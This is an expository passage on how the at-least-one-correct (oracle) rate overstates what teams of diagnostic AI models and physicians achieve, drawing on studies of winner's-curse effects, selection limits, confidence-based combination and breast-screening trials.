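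They compare two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving any problem. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right half the time on a single attempt. With ten attempts, A gets at least one right answer on 99.9% of problems, while B stays at 50%. But B may be more useful to a doctor who can learn which kinds of cases it handles, because its answers on those are always right.

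To tell such models apart, Dragoi and colleagues measure the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability, τ (tau). At a τ of 0.8, a problem counts only if the model gets it right on at least 80% of attempts, so model A scores 0% and model B 50%. On a set of mathematics tasks unlike those used in training, a real model with no additional training solved 14.9% of problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time. The at-least-one-correct rate over many attempts mostly reflects the lowest values of τ, where a problem counts even if the model hardly ever solves it.

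### The winner's curse

A reliability threshold removes some of the luck, but researchers still have to estimate each agent's reliability from a limited number of answers. Cakiroglu and colleagues studied what happens when an oracle then picks the agent with the highest estimated reliability. Their agents, which they call policies, solve geometry problems with diagrams rather than diagnose patients, so the results show how the statistics behave but not how often medical models differ.

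Reliability coverage is the share of problems that a policy solves with probability at least τ. The oracle uses the best policy for each problem, and the gap is the oracle's coverage minus that of the best single policy. If researchers knew the true probabilities, the gap would measure how much the policies complement each other. With estimates, it also includes the winner's curse, because the highest of several estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

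For example, suppose five policies each have a true 5% chance of solving a problem, and τ is 10%. None of them should count as covering it. If each policy gives 16 answers, it appears to clear the threshold when two or more are right, because 2/16 is 12.5% and 1/16 is only 6.3%. Each policy has a 19% chance of doing that by luck. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the five does, and the oracle would then count the problem as solved.

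Cakiroglu and colleagues trained five policies from the same vision-language model, on the same 400 problems and with the same settings. The policies differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices made during training, so there was no reason to expect any of them to specialize. Each then answered 240 new problems 16 times. Their average success rates were almost the same, from 35.5% to 37.6%. But at a τ of 10%, the oracle's coverage was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of the best single policy.

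To find out how much of this was luck, they used a procedure like dealing cards:

1. For each problem, collect all 80 results (five policies with 16 answers each), recorded only as right or wrong.
2. Shuffle the 80 results and deal them into five new groups of 16. The total number of right answers stays the same, but the groups no longer correspond to policies.
3. Treat the groups as if they were policies, and compute the oracle gap across all 240 problems.
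4. Repeat this 2,000 times and compare the resulting gaps with the original one.

After shuffling, no group can have a real advantage on any problem, so any remaining gap comes from chance. The average gap was still 9.6 points, about 85% of the original 11.3. In 7.4% of the shuffles, the gap was at least 11.3 points, so the test did not find significant evidence of real differences at the usual 5% level.

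The results at all four thresholds are in the table, with gaps in percentage points.

| Threshold τ | Right answers needed out of 16 | Original gap | Average gap after re-dealing | Re-deals with a gap at least as large | Gap when scored on separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 3.6% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 7.4% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 67% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 75% | −0.2 |

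At a threshold of 5%, one right answer in 16 is enough, so the measure is the same as an at-least-one-correct rate over 16 attempts. The original gap was significantly larger than chance only at this threshold, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran.

The last column comes from a more direct check. For each problem, Cakiroglu and colleagues chose the best policy using eight of its answers and scored it on the other eight. They also chose the best single policy from the first eight answers. A policy that won by luck on the first eight has no advantage on the second eight. At a τ of 10%, the gap was 0.020, or 2.0 points, compared with 14.8 points when they chose and scored on the same eight answers.

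Going from two policies to five widened the gap by 5.8 points, and re-dealing reproduced 5.1 of those points. Most of the apparent benefit of more policies therefore came from having more chances to be lucky.

### What the re-deal test can miss

The test does not prove that the five policies were identical. In simulations where the true gap was about 5 points, it detected the difference half the time with 16 answers per policy and 90% of the time with 64. When Cakiroglu and colleagues collected 64 answers per policy for the same 240 problems, the gap at a τ of 10% fell from 11.3 to 5.8 points. Re-dealing reproduced 4.7 of those 5.8 points. The smaller gap is still not significant, and even with 64 answers the test would usually miss a real gap of one or two points.

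The remainder after subtracting the re-dealt gap from the original gap, here 1.7 points, is not a safe estimate of the true gap. Luck also helps the best single policy, and its effect does not simply add to real differences. In simulations where each policy gave 16 answers and the true gap was at least 2 points, the remainder was only 14% to 35% of the true gap.

When some agents are better than others, as in most studies of diagnosis, shuffling can itself create a large gap because it moves some of the strong agents' right answers to the weak ones. Cakiroglu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that also keeps each policy's total number of right answers fixed. This made little difference for the five similar policies. But when they added five policies based on a smaller, weaker model, the gap was 15.0 points, of which the first test reproduced 14.8 and the second only 10.3. The difference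 was significant only in the second test.

Both tests did find specialists when the researchers deliberately trained them. They trained one policy on geometry problems and another on a broader set of visual mathematics problems, both for three times as long as the five original policies. Each policy outperformed the other on its own kind of problem. The gap at a τ of 10% was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after simple re-dealing, and none of the 2,000 re-deals produced a gap as large. This gap was less than half as large as the gap for the five similar policies, but the evidence that it reflected real differences was much stronger. The size of an oracle gap therefore does not reliably show whether agents have different strengths.

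### Different models and separate samples

Policies that differ only in their random seed are an extreme case. Studies of diagnosis usually combine models from different companies, which are more likely to have lasting strengths of their own. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested nine different models on 5,000 questions, and at least one was right on 82.7% of them. To test whether this was luck, the researchers collected ten answers from each model to each question and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were. The oracle's score stayed close to 82.7%, so much of its advantage with these models would reappear if they answered again.

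Sheng and colleagues' three models resemble those nine more than they resemble the five geometry policies, so luck may account for only a small part of the 96.3%. The researchers ran each model only once on each case, so they can't measure luck's share from their data. They would need to run every model on every case several times. Shuffling the three existing answers to each case among the models would not help, because the number of right answers per case would stay the same, and so would the at-least-one-correct rate.

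*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that even a gap that does reappear is only an opportunity, because there may be no rule that can identify the right model before seeing the answers.

Luck also inflates the scores of other kinds of oracle. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied a common method in which one model answers a question many times and the most frequent answer wins. On hard questions, the model's most likely answer can be wrong, and more votes then make the wrong result more certain. Bahuguna therefore computed the score of an oracle that uses the correct answers to choose how many votes to take on each question, just as the oracle in a diagnosis study uses them to choose an agent.

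The test used 198 graduate-level science questions and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which answered each question about 64 times. With a choice of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 votes, the oracle scored 46.1% for Qwen and 40.7% for Llama. Bahuguna then split the answers at random into two halves, used one half to choose the number of votes and the other to score that choice, and repeated this 500 times. The oracle's scores fell to 43.9% for Qwen and 38.1% for Llama.

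The models' accuracy with a single answer was 34.2% and 27.3%, so almost a fifth of the oracle's apparent improvement disappeared. In a later check, where the oracle could also use all the available votes, the overstatement was 4.3 points for Qwen and 4.9 for Llama. Most of the improvement remained in both cases, but neither of the two practical methods Bahuguna tried for deciding when to vote was noticeably more accurate than always taking 64 votes.

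## What the measure implies for a team that must give one answer

A team that commits to a single diagnosis can fail in cases that the at-least-one-correct rate counts as successes. It can also succeed in cases that the rate counts as failures. To link the two scores, sort the cases into those that every agent gets right, the split cases, and those that every agent gets wrong. If these make up shares R, S and W of all cases, then

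team accuracy = R × k + S × c + W × n,

where

- k is the share of the all-right cases in which the team keeps the correct diagnosis,
- c is the share of the split cases in which it chooses a correct diagnosis,
- n is the share of the all-wrong cases in which it produces a correct diagnosis that no agent had given.

The at-least-one-correct rate is R + S. It depends only on the agents' separate answers, while k, c and n depend on what the team does with them. Subtracting one score from the other gives

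at-least-one-correct rate − team accuracy = R × (1 − k) + S × (1 − c) − W × n.

In the ten invented cases, R is 30%, S is 60% and W is 10%. The physician kept the correct diagnosis in cases 1 to 3, chose correctly in four of the six split cases and had no new idea in case 10. Her accuracy was therefore 30% + 60% × 4/6, or 70%. This is 20 points below the rate of 90% because she got two split cases wrong.

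### Choosing among the given answers

Suppose the team does nothing except pick one of its agents' answers. It cannot go wrong when every agent is right, so k is 1, and it cannot be right when every agent is wrong, so n is 0. The formula shrinks to

team accuracy = R + S × c.

Sheng and colleagues gave NEJM quiz cases to three models. All three were right on 171 cases, all three were wrong on 10, and on the other 91 some were right and some were wrong. Any method of choosing among the three answers gets the 171 right and the 10 wrong, so the choice of method can affect only the 91 split cases.

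| How the team chooses | Right in split cases (of 91) | Right in all cases (of 272) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Doubao | 22 (24%) | 193 | 71.0% |
| One model at random | 54.3 on average (60%) | 225.3 | 82.8% |
| Always GPT-4o | 70 (77%) | 241 | 88.6% |
| Always Claude 3.7 | 71 (78%) | 242 | 89.0% |
| Majority vote | 72 (79%) | 243 | 89.3% |
| Oracle | 91 (100%) | 262 | 96.3% |

A doctor who reads all three answers must choose correctly in 71 of the 91 split cases (78%) to match a colleague who uses only Claude. Reaching 94% overall accuracy would take 85 correct choices (93%). Picking an answer at random gives an overall accuracy of 82.8%, which is the average of the three models' accuracies and about six points below Claude's.

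Adding Doubao, the weakest model, to Claude and GPT-4o cannot lower the at-least-one-correct rate. But if the team chose one model's answer at random, including Doubao would reduce its accuracy from 88.8% to 82.8%.

Cakiroglu and colleagues prove an equivalent result for routers, programs that look at a problem and decide which agent should answer it. Their routing identity is

oracle's score − router's score = share of split cases × router's error rate on them.

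This is the earlier subtraction with k set to 1 and n set to 0. The subtraction is stated for reliability coverage, which includes single right-or-wrong answers as a special case.

The identity also implies that a router beats the best single agent only if its error rate on split cases is below the oracle gap divided by the share of split cases. For the NEJM counts, this break-even error rate is 20/91, or 22%, equivalent to the required 78% success rate.

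The required accuracy varies a lot between studies. The five geometry policies that Cakiroglu and colleagues trained disagreed on 23.3% of problems and had an apparent oracle gap of 11.3 points, so a router needed to be right on only 51.8% of the disagreements. None of the routers they tested produced a detectable gain, but much of the apparent gap was sampling noise. In a control experiment where a visible feature of each problem determined which policy was the specialist, a router recovered 7.9 points of a 14.6-point gap.

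A clinic would need a similar clue, something about the patient that indicates which model's diagnosis to use. Age is one of a few possible clues in the NEJM results. GPT-4o was right in 19 of the 20 cases with children aged 1 to 12, compared with 16 for Claude, while Claude did better with both infants and adults. Using GPT-4o for those 20 children and Claude for everyone else would have given 245 correct diagnoses, or 90.1%. That recovers 3 of the 20 cases in the oracle gap, and even this is probably optimistic because the rule comes from the same cases used to test it.

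### The best member and the best answer

Most research on human-AI teams compares the team with its best single member. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, uses a stricter standard, the pointwise-minimum benchmark. Both start from a loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is, but they take the average and the minimum in opposite orders:

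- Best single member: average each agent's loss over all cases, then take the smallest average.
- Pointwise minimum: take the smallest loss on each case, then average these over all cases.

Suppose a correct diagnosis has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1. The smallest loss among the agents on a case is then 1 only if all of them are wrong, so its average is the share of cases that every agent gets wrong, or one minus the at-least-one-correct rate. For the NEJM models, the best-member benchmark is the 30 errors made by the most accurate model, and the pointwise-minimum benchmark is the 10 cases that every model got wrong.

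Ferrario proves that a team that only selects among its members' answers cannot beat the stricter benchmark. The argument is short:

1. On any case, the team's answer is the same as some member's answer.
2. The team's loss on that case is therefore at least as large as the smallest loss among the members.
3. Since this is true of every case, it is also true of the average.

Adding more stages of selection does not let a team score above the share of cases in which at least one member is correct. If an assistant chooses between two models' answers and a specialist then chooses between the assistant's pick and her own answer, the final answer still comes from one of the models or the specialist. The limit holds however accurate the members are and however well the team chooses. Even a team that picks a correct answer whenever a member gives one only equals the limit.

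A team can pass one benchmark and fail the other. In one of Ferrario's examples, two agents each have an average loss of 2, the better prediction on each case has a loss of 0, and the team has a loss of 1. The team's loss is 1 better than its best member's but 1 worse than the pointwise minimum. Ferrario considers both benchmarks legitimate and recommends the stricter one where single errors matter, as in diagnosis and triage.

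The measure is a suitable target for a team that must give one answer, because it shows how many correct diagnoses the team had available and did not use. It is too severe as a pass mark, since a team that got 255 of the NEJM cases right would make 13 fewer errors than Claude and still fail.

A similar limit applies to teams that average probabilities. Suppose one agent puts the chance of a disease at 60% and another at 80%, and the team settles on 70%. The 80% estimate was better than the team's if the patient has the disease, and the 60% estimate was better if not. Ferrario shows that on yes-or-no questions, no rule that keeps the team's answer between its members' probabilities can beat the pointwise minimum, which is the loss of the best member on each case. This holds for any scoring method that never penalizes putting more probability on the truth.

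A team can avoid this limit by giving an estimate higher or lower than both agents' estimates. One such rule doubles the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease). If both agents estimate an 80% chance of disease, the team's estimate is 94%, which is better than either agent's if the patient has the disease and worse if not.

The truth can lie between two numerical estimates, but not between two diagnoses such as tuberculosis and lymphoma. If two doctors measure a 12 mm tumour as 10 mm and 14 mm, their average is correct.

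### Possible and actual improvement

In *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024) measure both what a team could gain and what it does gain. They define complementarity potential as all the errors of the better member, since a perfect team would correct every one. The inherent part of this potential consists of the errors that the other member's answer would correct, and the collaborative part consists of the cases that neither member gets right.

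In their example, a human and an AI each make 25 decisions. The AI is wrong in 13, the human is wrong in 15, and both are wrong in 5. The potential is 13, which consists of an inherent part of 8 (the oracle gap expressed as a number of cases) and a collaborative part of 5 (the number of all-wrong cases).

The team in the example then makes 9 errors, so it realizes 4 of the 13. Those 4 are a net result:

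| What the team did | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Adopted the human's correct answer where the AI was wrong | +3 |
| Found a correct answer where both were wrong | +3 |
| Got a case wrong that the AI alone had right | −2 |
| **Total** | **+4** |

Hemmer and colleagues count the two losses in the collaborative part, which lowers it from 3 to 1. This can mislead, because a team that follows the human's wrong answer over the AI's correct one has simply chosen badly. Reporting k, c and n separately avoids the problem.

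The at-least-one-correct rate can reveal little about how much a physician could contribute. Claude missed 30 NEJM cases, and the physician majority was right in only 8 of them. The other 22, which the rate counts as failures, made up most of the room for improvement.

Hemmer and colleagues trace the potential to two sources: one member may have information that the other lacks, or may be better at using the same information. In an experiment on house prices, they showed people a photograph of each house that the AI did not receive. In another, they paired people with image classifiers whose abilities differed from their own. Both kinds of difference increased the inherent potential and the improvement that teams achieved. The NEJM quiz offers only the second kind, because everyone receives the same image and text. It may therefore understate what a physician who has examined the patient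 can add.

### Why confidence does not settle the choice

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that following the more confident of two agents can fail even if both are perfectly calibrated. An agent is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 60% chance of disease, 60% have the disease, and likewise for every other percentage.

This example uses the method of their proof. Agents P and Q estimate the chance that each of 24 patients is ill, and each diagnoses illness when its estimate is above 50%.

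| Patients | Truth | P's estimate | Q's estimate | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ill | 60% | 30% | P |
| 2 | well | 60% | 0% | Q |
| 7 | well | 0% | 30% | both |
| 3 | ill | 30% | 60% | Q |
| 2 | well | 0% | 60% | P |
| 7 | well | 30% | 0% | both |

Both agents are calibrated. P gives five patients a 60% chance of being ill, and three of them are. It gives ten patients a 30% chance, and three of those are ill. The nine patients it gives a 0% chance are all well. The same is true of Q.

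Each agent alone is right about 19 of the 24 patients (79%), and for every patient at least one agent is right. If a doctor follows whichever estimate is further from 50%, she is right about only 18 patients (75%), fewer than either agent. For each of the six ill patients, the estimates are 30% and 60%, so she follows the 30% and declares the patient well. Averaging the two estimates gives 45% for each of these six, so she would still declare them well and be right about 18 patients.

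Peng and colleagues prove that this problem affects nearly every fixed rule for combining calibrated estimates on yes-or-no questions. A rule that is never less accurate than the worst agent, in any population of patients, must always follow the same agent, apart from ties at 50% and cases where another agent is completely certain. For any other rule, they take estimates on which the rule overrides an agent and construct a group of patients for whom the override is wrong. They do this for each agent and combine the groups into one population, in which the rule is less accurate than every agent.

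If the doctor follows P except when Q gives exactly 0%, she is right about 21 of the 24 patients. The exception corrects P's two false alarms, and it is safe because Q is calibrated, so no patient it gives 0% is ill. Making the same exception at 5% would not be as safe, because a few of those patients might be ill, and they could be the ones on whom P disagrees with Q.

The theorem concerns guarantees and does not imply that combining agents usually fails. In the example, a doctor with records of earlier patients could learn that estimates of 60% and 30% together always mean illness, and would then diagnose all 24 correctly. But at another clinic, with other calibrated agents, the same pair of estimates could always mean that the patient is well. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team needs either members whose errors are independent or data on how its members' combined answers relate to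 the truth. They also note that the theorem does not obviously extend to questions with more than two possible answers, which include most diagnoses.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, ask how correlated two agents' errors can be before confidence stops helping a team choose between their answers. They assume that each agent's evidence follows a bell curve and that its confidence reflects the strength of that evidence. As errors become more correlated in this model, a disagreement increasingly means both agents have weak evidence, so confidence is a poorer guide to which one is right. Above a threshold correlation, no rule based on the agents' answers and confidence can beat the better agent, though a team can match its accuracy by always following it.

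The proof breaks down the team's accuracy in the same way as the NEJM table. Accuracy is the share of cases that both agents get right, plus the share in which they disagree multiplied by the chance of choosing correctly. The threshold is the point at which the best possible way of choosing between the agents is no better than always siding with the more accurate one.

Guo and colleagues compared the threshold with data on 4,000 pairs of people and image-recognition models. In the 2,153 pairs below it, the team beat its better member by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other 1,847, the average gain was 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

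The exact threshold is hard to apply to diagnosis. Guo and colleagues' general formula for it is exact only for agents that are right about half the time. For two equally accurate agents near that level, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. Guo and colleagues use this shortcut for agents that are each right 80% of the time and get a threshold of 0.8. Their general formula gives 3.2 for the same agents, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

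A low correlation is also not enough if one agent is much better than the other. The errors of Claude and the physician majority had a correlation of only about 0.14, but Claude was right in 123 of the 131 cases where exactly one of them was right. Someone choosing between their answers would need to choose correctly in more than 94% of those cases to do better than Claude alone.

### If the right answer always wins

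Team accuracy equals the at-least-one-correct rate if k and c are both 1 and n is 0. This means that whoever has the right answer always convinces the rest, and the team never finds a correct answer that nobody began with. Otherwise, the two scores are equal only if the number of new correct answers happens to match the number the team loses.

The psychologist Irving Lorge and the statistician Herbert Solomon made this assumption explicit in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (1955). A eureka-type problem is one whose solution people recognize as soon as they see it. In their first model, a group solves such a problem if at least one member can. If the members succeed independently, the formula for independent agents gives the group's chance of success. Lorge and Solomon wanted to know whether groups outperform individuals simply because a group is more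 likely to include someone who can solve the problem. For such problems, it is reasonable to assume that the group accepts the solution.

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when groups accept a correct member's answer. He distinguished tasks on which "truth wins", where one correct member is enough, from those on which "truth-supported wins", where a correct member needs the support of a second. Mathematics problems tend to be of the first type, and vocabulary and analogy questions of the second.

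If one correct model were enough for the team to give the right answer, the three NEJM models would get 262 cases right. If a correct model needed at least one other to agree with it, they would get only the 243 cases in which at least two were correct, the same number as by majority vote.

*Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) sets out four conditions under which a group member who has the correct answer can demonstrate it to the others. Diagnosis meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

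1. **The group shares a system of concepts.** Physicians mostly do, since they use the same disease names and often the same published criteria. Language models learned from the same literature.
2. **The group has enough information.** This often fails. For the patient with swollen lymph nodes, no argument can settle the diagnosis until the biopsy result arrives. Quiz cases are more favourable, because the editors choose patients whose diagnosis is known and list it among the options.
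3. **Members who are wrong can recognize the right answer when they see it.** This depends on the disease. A missed fracture may be obvious once someone points to it on the X-ray. A rare metabolic disorder may not be, to a doctor who has never seen one.
4. **The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.** A language model can produce an explanation in seconds, but it can explain a wrong diagnosis just as fluently, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

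Some diagnoses therefore resemble mathematics problems, and the at-least-one-correct rate may be close to what a careful team would achieve on them. Many others depend on weighing incomplete evidence, so a lone correct agent cannot prove its answer to the rest of the team. A study that reports a single rate for both types combined does not show how many cases belong to each.

### Answers that nobody began with

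The opposite objection is that the rate can be too low, because people who discuss a case can reach an answer that nobody gave at first. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer. The radiologist sees which parts of the scan the AI relied on, combines this with the patient's history and realizes that the tumour is benign, so the final answer is right even though both first answers were wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats such outcomes as the main difference between real interaction and relying on one side or the other. Guo and colleagues likewise exclude from their limits any discussion that generates new answers.

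In Lorge and Solomon's second model, a group can solve a problem that no member would solve alone. The model divides a problem into stages and assumes that the group completes a stage if any member can. Suppose a diagnosis has two stages, recognizing an unusual rash and knowing which disease causes both that rash and kidney failure, and each of three doctors has an independent 50% chance at each stage. One doctor alone makes the diagnosis 25% of the time. If the three work separately, the at-least-one-correct rate is 57.8%. If they share what they know at each stage, the group succeeds 76.6% of the time.

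How far discussion can raise a team's accuracy above the at-least-one-correct rate depends on how many cases every agent got wrong. With the NEJM models, there were only ten such cases. Even if discussion solved all ten, beating the rate of 96.3% would require the team to choose correctly in more than 81 of the 91 cases that only some models got right. On harder cases, where the share that every agent gets wrong is larger, a team has more opportunity to exceed the at-least-one-correct rate.

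Discussion can also make a team abandon a correct diagnosis. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) set two limits on the errors of an AI that exchanges lists of possible answers with a person over several rounds. The first limits how often the AI's list omits a correct answer that the person already had, an error they call counterfactual harm. The second limits how often the list fails to add a correct answer that the person lacked. After each case, once the true answer is known, an algorithm adjusts the AI's lists to keep both error rates within their limits.

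The choice of limits predictably affected the final accuracy of people solving picture puzzles and of language models simulating a diagnostic consultation. But the limits apply to the AI's list, and the user must still choose from it. Suppose a physician's own list contains the right disease in 60% of cases, and the AI keeps it in 95% of those cases and adds it in half of the rest. The AI's list would then contain the right disease in 77% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is the highest accuracy that someone choosing from the list could reach.

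A confirming test is a stronger reply because the doctor can then choose based on evidence instead of persuasion. If she could check every proposed diagnosis with a test that never erred, c would be 1 and her accuracy in choosing among the proposals could match the at-least-one-correct rate. If the test led to the right choice in only 90% of split cases, the NEJM team would get about 253 cases right, or 93.0%, still clearly better than Claude's 89.0%.

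The testing would take considerable time and effort. When some models are right and others wrong on a multiple-choice question, they have chosen different options, so the doctor could test only the patients on whom the models disagree. That would still mean testing between 91 and 101 of the 272 patients, depending on how many of the ten all-wrong cases also produced disagreement. A perfect test would add 20 correct diagnoses to Claude's total, roughly one for every five patients tested. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* recommends weighing such gains against the time and effort they require. Neither the at-least-one-correct rate nor team accuracy includes that time and effort.

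## Wrong answers, false alarms and grading errors

Wrong answers do not lower the at-least-one-correct rate when another agent is right. In the 262 NEJM quiz cases in which at least one of Sheng and colleagues' three models was right, the models also gave 110 wrong answers, none of which affected the rate.

A doctor given sarcoidosis, tuberculosis and lymphoma as possible diagnoses for the patient with swollen lymph nodes may have to investigate all three. *EarlyDx* (2026), a set of test cases from an emergency department, penalizes surplus diagnoses by reporting precision as well as recall. Recall is the share of the reference diagnoses that the system found, and precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that match a reference diagnosis. If the patient has lymphoma, the three pooled answers have a recall of 100% but a precision of 33%. When each patient has one reference diagnosis,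 the at-least-one-correct rate is the recall of the pooled answers.

Following several leads can be expensive. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft tested a system in which a language model plays a panel of physicians and orders tests. One panel's tests cost an estimated $4,735 per case. Several panels working in parallel raised accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5%, but their tests cost $7,184 per case, with duplicates counted once. The extra tests cost about $68,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

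### When any agent raises an alarm

The at-least-one-correct rule requires the reference diagnosis. A clinic without one can use a similar-sounding rule and treat the patient as possibly ill if any agent raises an alarm. This any-alarm rule applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mammogram shows cancer. In studies of such questions, the agents are usually called readers.

Two figures describe the rule's performance. Sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom it raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it does not. An ill person goes unnoticed only if every reader misses the disease, and a healthy person avoids a false alarm only if every reader gives the all-clear. If k readers have sensitivities s₁, …, sₖ and specificities t₁, …, tₖ, and they err independently among both the ill and the healthy, then

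sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

specificity = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₖ.

In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) derive the same formulas for two tests and note that doctors also call the rule "believe the positive". For three readers who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the rule's sensitivity is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and its specificity is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

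Suppose these readers screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill. The table compares the results expected on average under the any-alarm rule and under stricter rules.

| Who must raise an alarm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 healthy people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader working alone | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90 | 990 |
| Any of three readers | 99.9% | 72.9% | 99.9 | 2,683 |
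| At least two of three | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2 | 277 |
| All three | 72.9% | 99.9% | 72.9 | 10 |

The any-alarm rule finds about ten more ill people than one reader does, but it raises 1,693 more false alarms, or 171 for each additional person found. Only 3.6% of its alarms are correct, compared with 8.3% for one reader.

For the same three readers, the at-least-one-correct rate is 99.9% among both ill and healthy people. The oracle reaches that score by using the alarm when the patient is ill and the all-clear when the patient is healthy. A clinic has to apply one rule to everybody, and with the any-alarm rule it would be right about only 73.2% of people, compared with 90% for a single reader.

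Requiring two alarms works much better in this example, but the best number depends on the readers and on how serious a missed disease is. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* tested groups of up to 15 radiologists. The researchers used half of the mammograms to choose how many radiologists had to raise an alarm, and the other half to check the result. By adjusting this number, they could find more cancers, raise fewer false alarms or improve overall accuracy.

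Real readers do not err independently, which can raise or lower the figures. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that the any-alarm rule is more sensitive when readers tend to miss different ill people, and more specific when they tend to raise false alarms about the same healthy people. With three readers at 90% specificity, the rule's specificity can range from 70%, if no two readers share a false alarm, to 90%, if they share all of them. In the example, that means between 990 and 2,970 false alarms.

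### Breast screening

Many European screening programmes have two readers look at each mammogram, and some are now testing AI as an additional reader or as a replacement for one of them. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added a commercial AI program to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a meeting of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further examination.

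| Readers | Sent to the meeting | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 887 | 494 | 88 |
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

The AI added 861 cases to the meeting's workload and led to 149 more recalls and ten more cancers found. Many of its false alarms were for women whom a radiologist had also flagged. If the AI's false alarms had been unrelated to the radiologists', the three readers together would have raised about 2,320 false alarms instead of the actual 2,149. The study's follow-up was too short to show which cancers all three readers had missed, so its data cannot give the true sensitivity of any of these combinations.

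*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had longer follow-up and covered 45,602 women screened at two centres in London. It compared the original two human readers with a pair consisting of the first human reader and an AI program from Google. Cases that needed arbitration went to two further readers, who decided together whether to recall the woman. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

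| Readers | When the case counts as a recall | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | Either reader recalls | 55.7% | 91.3% |
| Two humans | After arbitration | 48.0% | 96.5% |
| Human and AI | Either reader recalls | 65.4% | 88.2% |
| Human and AI | After arbitration | 49.2% | 96.8% |

The sensitivities look low because the study also counts cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the screening, many of which no reader could be expected to see. Under the any-alarm rule, the pair with the AI found 9.7 percentage points more of the cancers than the two humans. After arbitration, the advantage was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

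For the pair with the AI, arbitration removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and about 117 correct ones. The AI had flagged 93 of the cancers that the arbitrators dismissed. Doctors had originally found most of these only later, between screenings or at the next one, so dismissing them lost the AI's early warning.

The arbitrators had some reason to doubt those warnings. The AI also marks the area it finds suspicious, and Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. A score based only on whether the AI recalled the woman counts these cases as correct, although a doctor who examined the marked area would have found no cancer there. When the researchers also required the right location, the AI's sensitivity for cancers that appeared between screenings fell from 27% to 16%.

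Using the AI also halved the number of human readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total reading time falls by about 40%. That estimate leaves out the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process, who would still need two human readers.

### Combining readers without believing every alarm

A rule that raises an alarm whenever any reader does can never be more specific than its least specific reader. Other ways of combining readers can improve both sensitivity and specificity, as Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*. Nine physicians and an AI model judged whether 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients showed signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The reference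 diagnosis was the majority opinion of the other physicians who had reviewed the same X-ray.

The researchers then calculated how different ways of combining the judgements would have performed. The physicians never saw the AI's answers.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | X-rays a physician must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 72.7% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 100% |
| AI alone | 78.9% | 86.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
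| Physician, with AI deciding when the physician is unsure | 73.5% | 85.6% | 82.4% | 100% |
| AI, with a physician deciding when the AI is unsure | 79.6% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 20.7% |
| Average of the two ratings | 77.4% | 89.0% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Weighted average | 79.5% | 89.7% | 87.1% | 100% |

Letting the AI go first worked well because it tended to be unsure about X-rays that physicians read more accurately than it did. It was unsure about 20.8% of the X-rays, and physicians were right on 69.8% of those, compared with 59.6% for the AI. Physicians said they were unsure about only 5.6%, so the method that waited for them to ask for help rarely used the AI. The number of patients was small, and the confidence intervals for the AI alone and the best combinations overlap.

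Farzaneh and colleagues did not test an any-alarm rule, but their figures imply that its specificity would have been between 70.2% and 83.8%, lower than that of any of the four combinations in the table.

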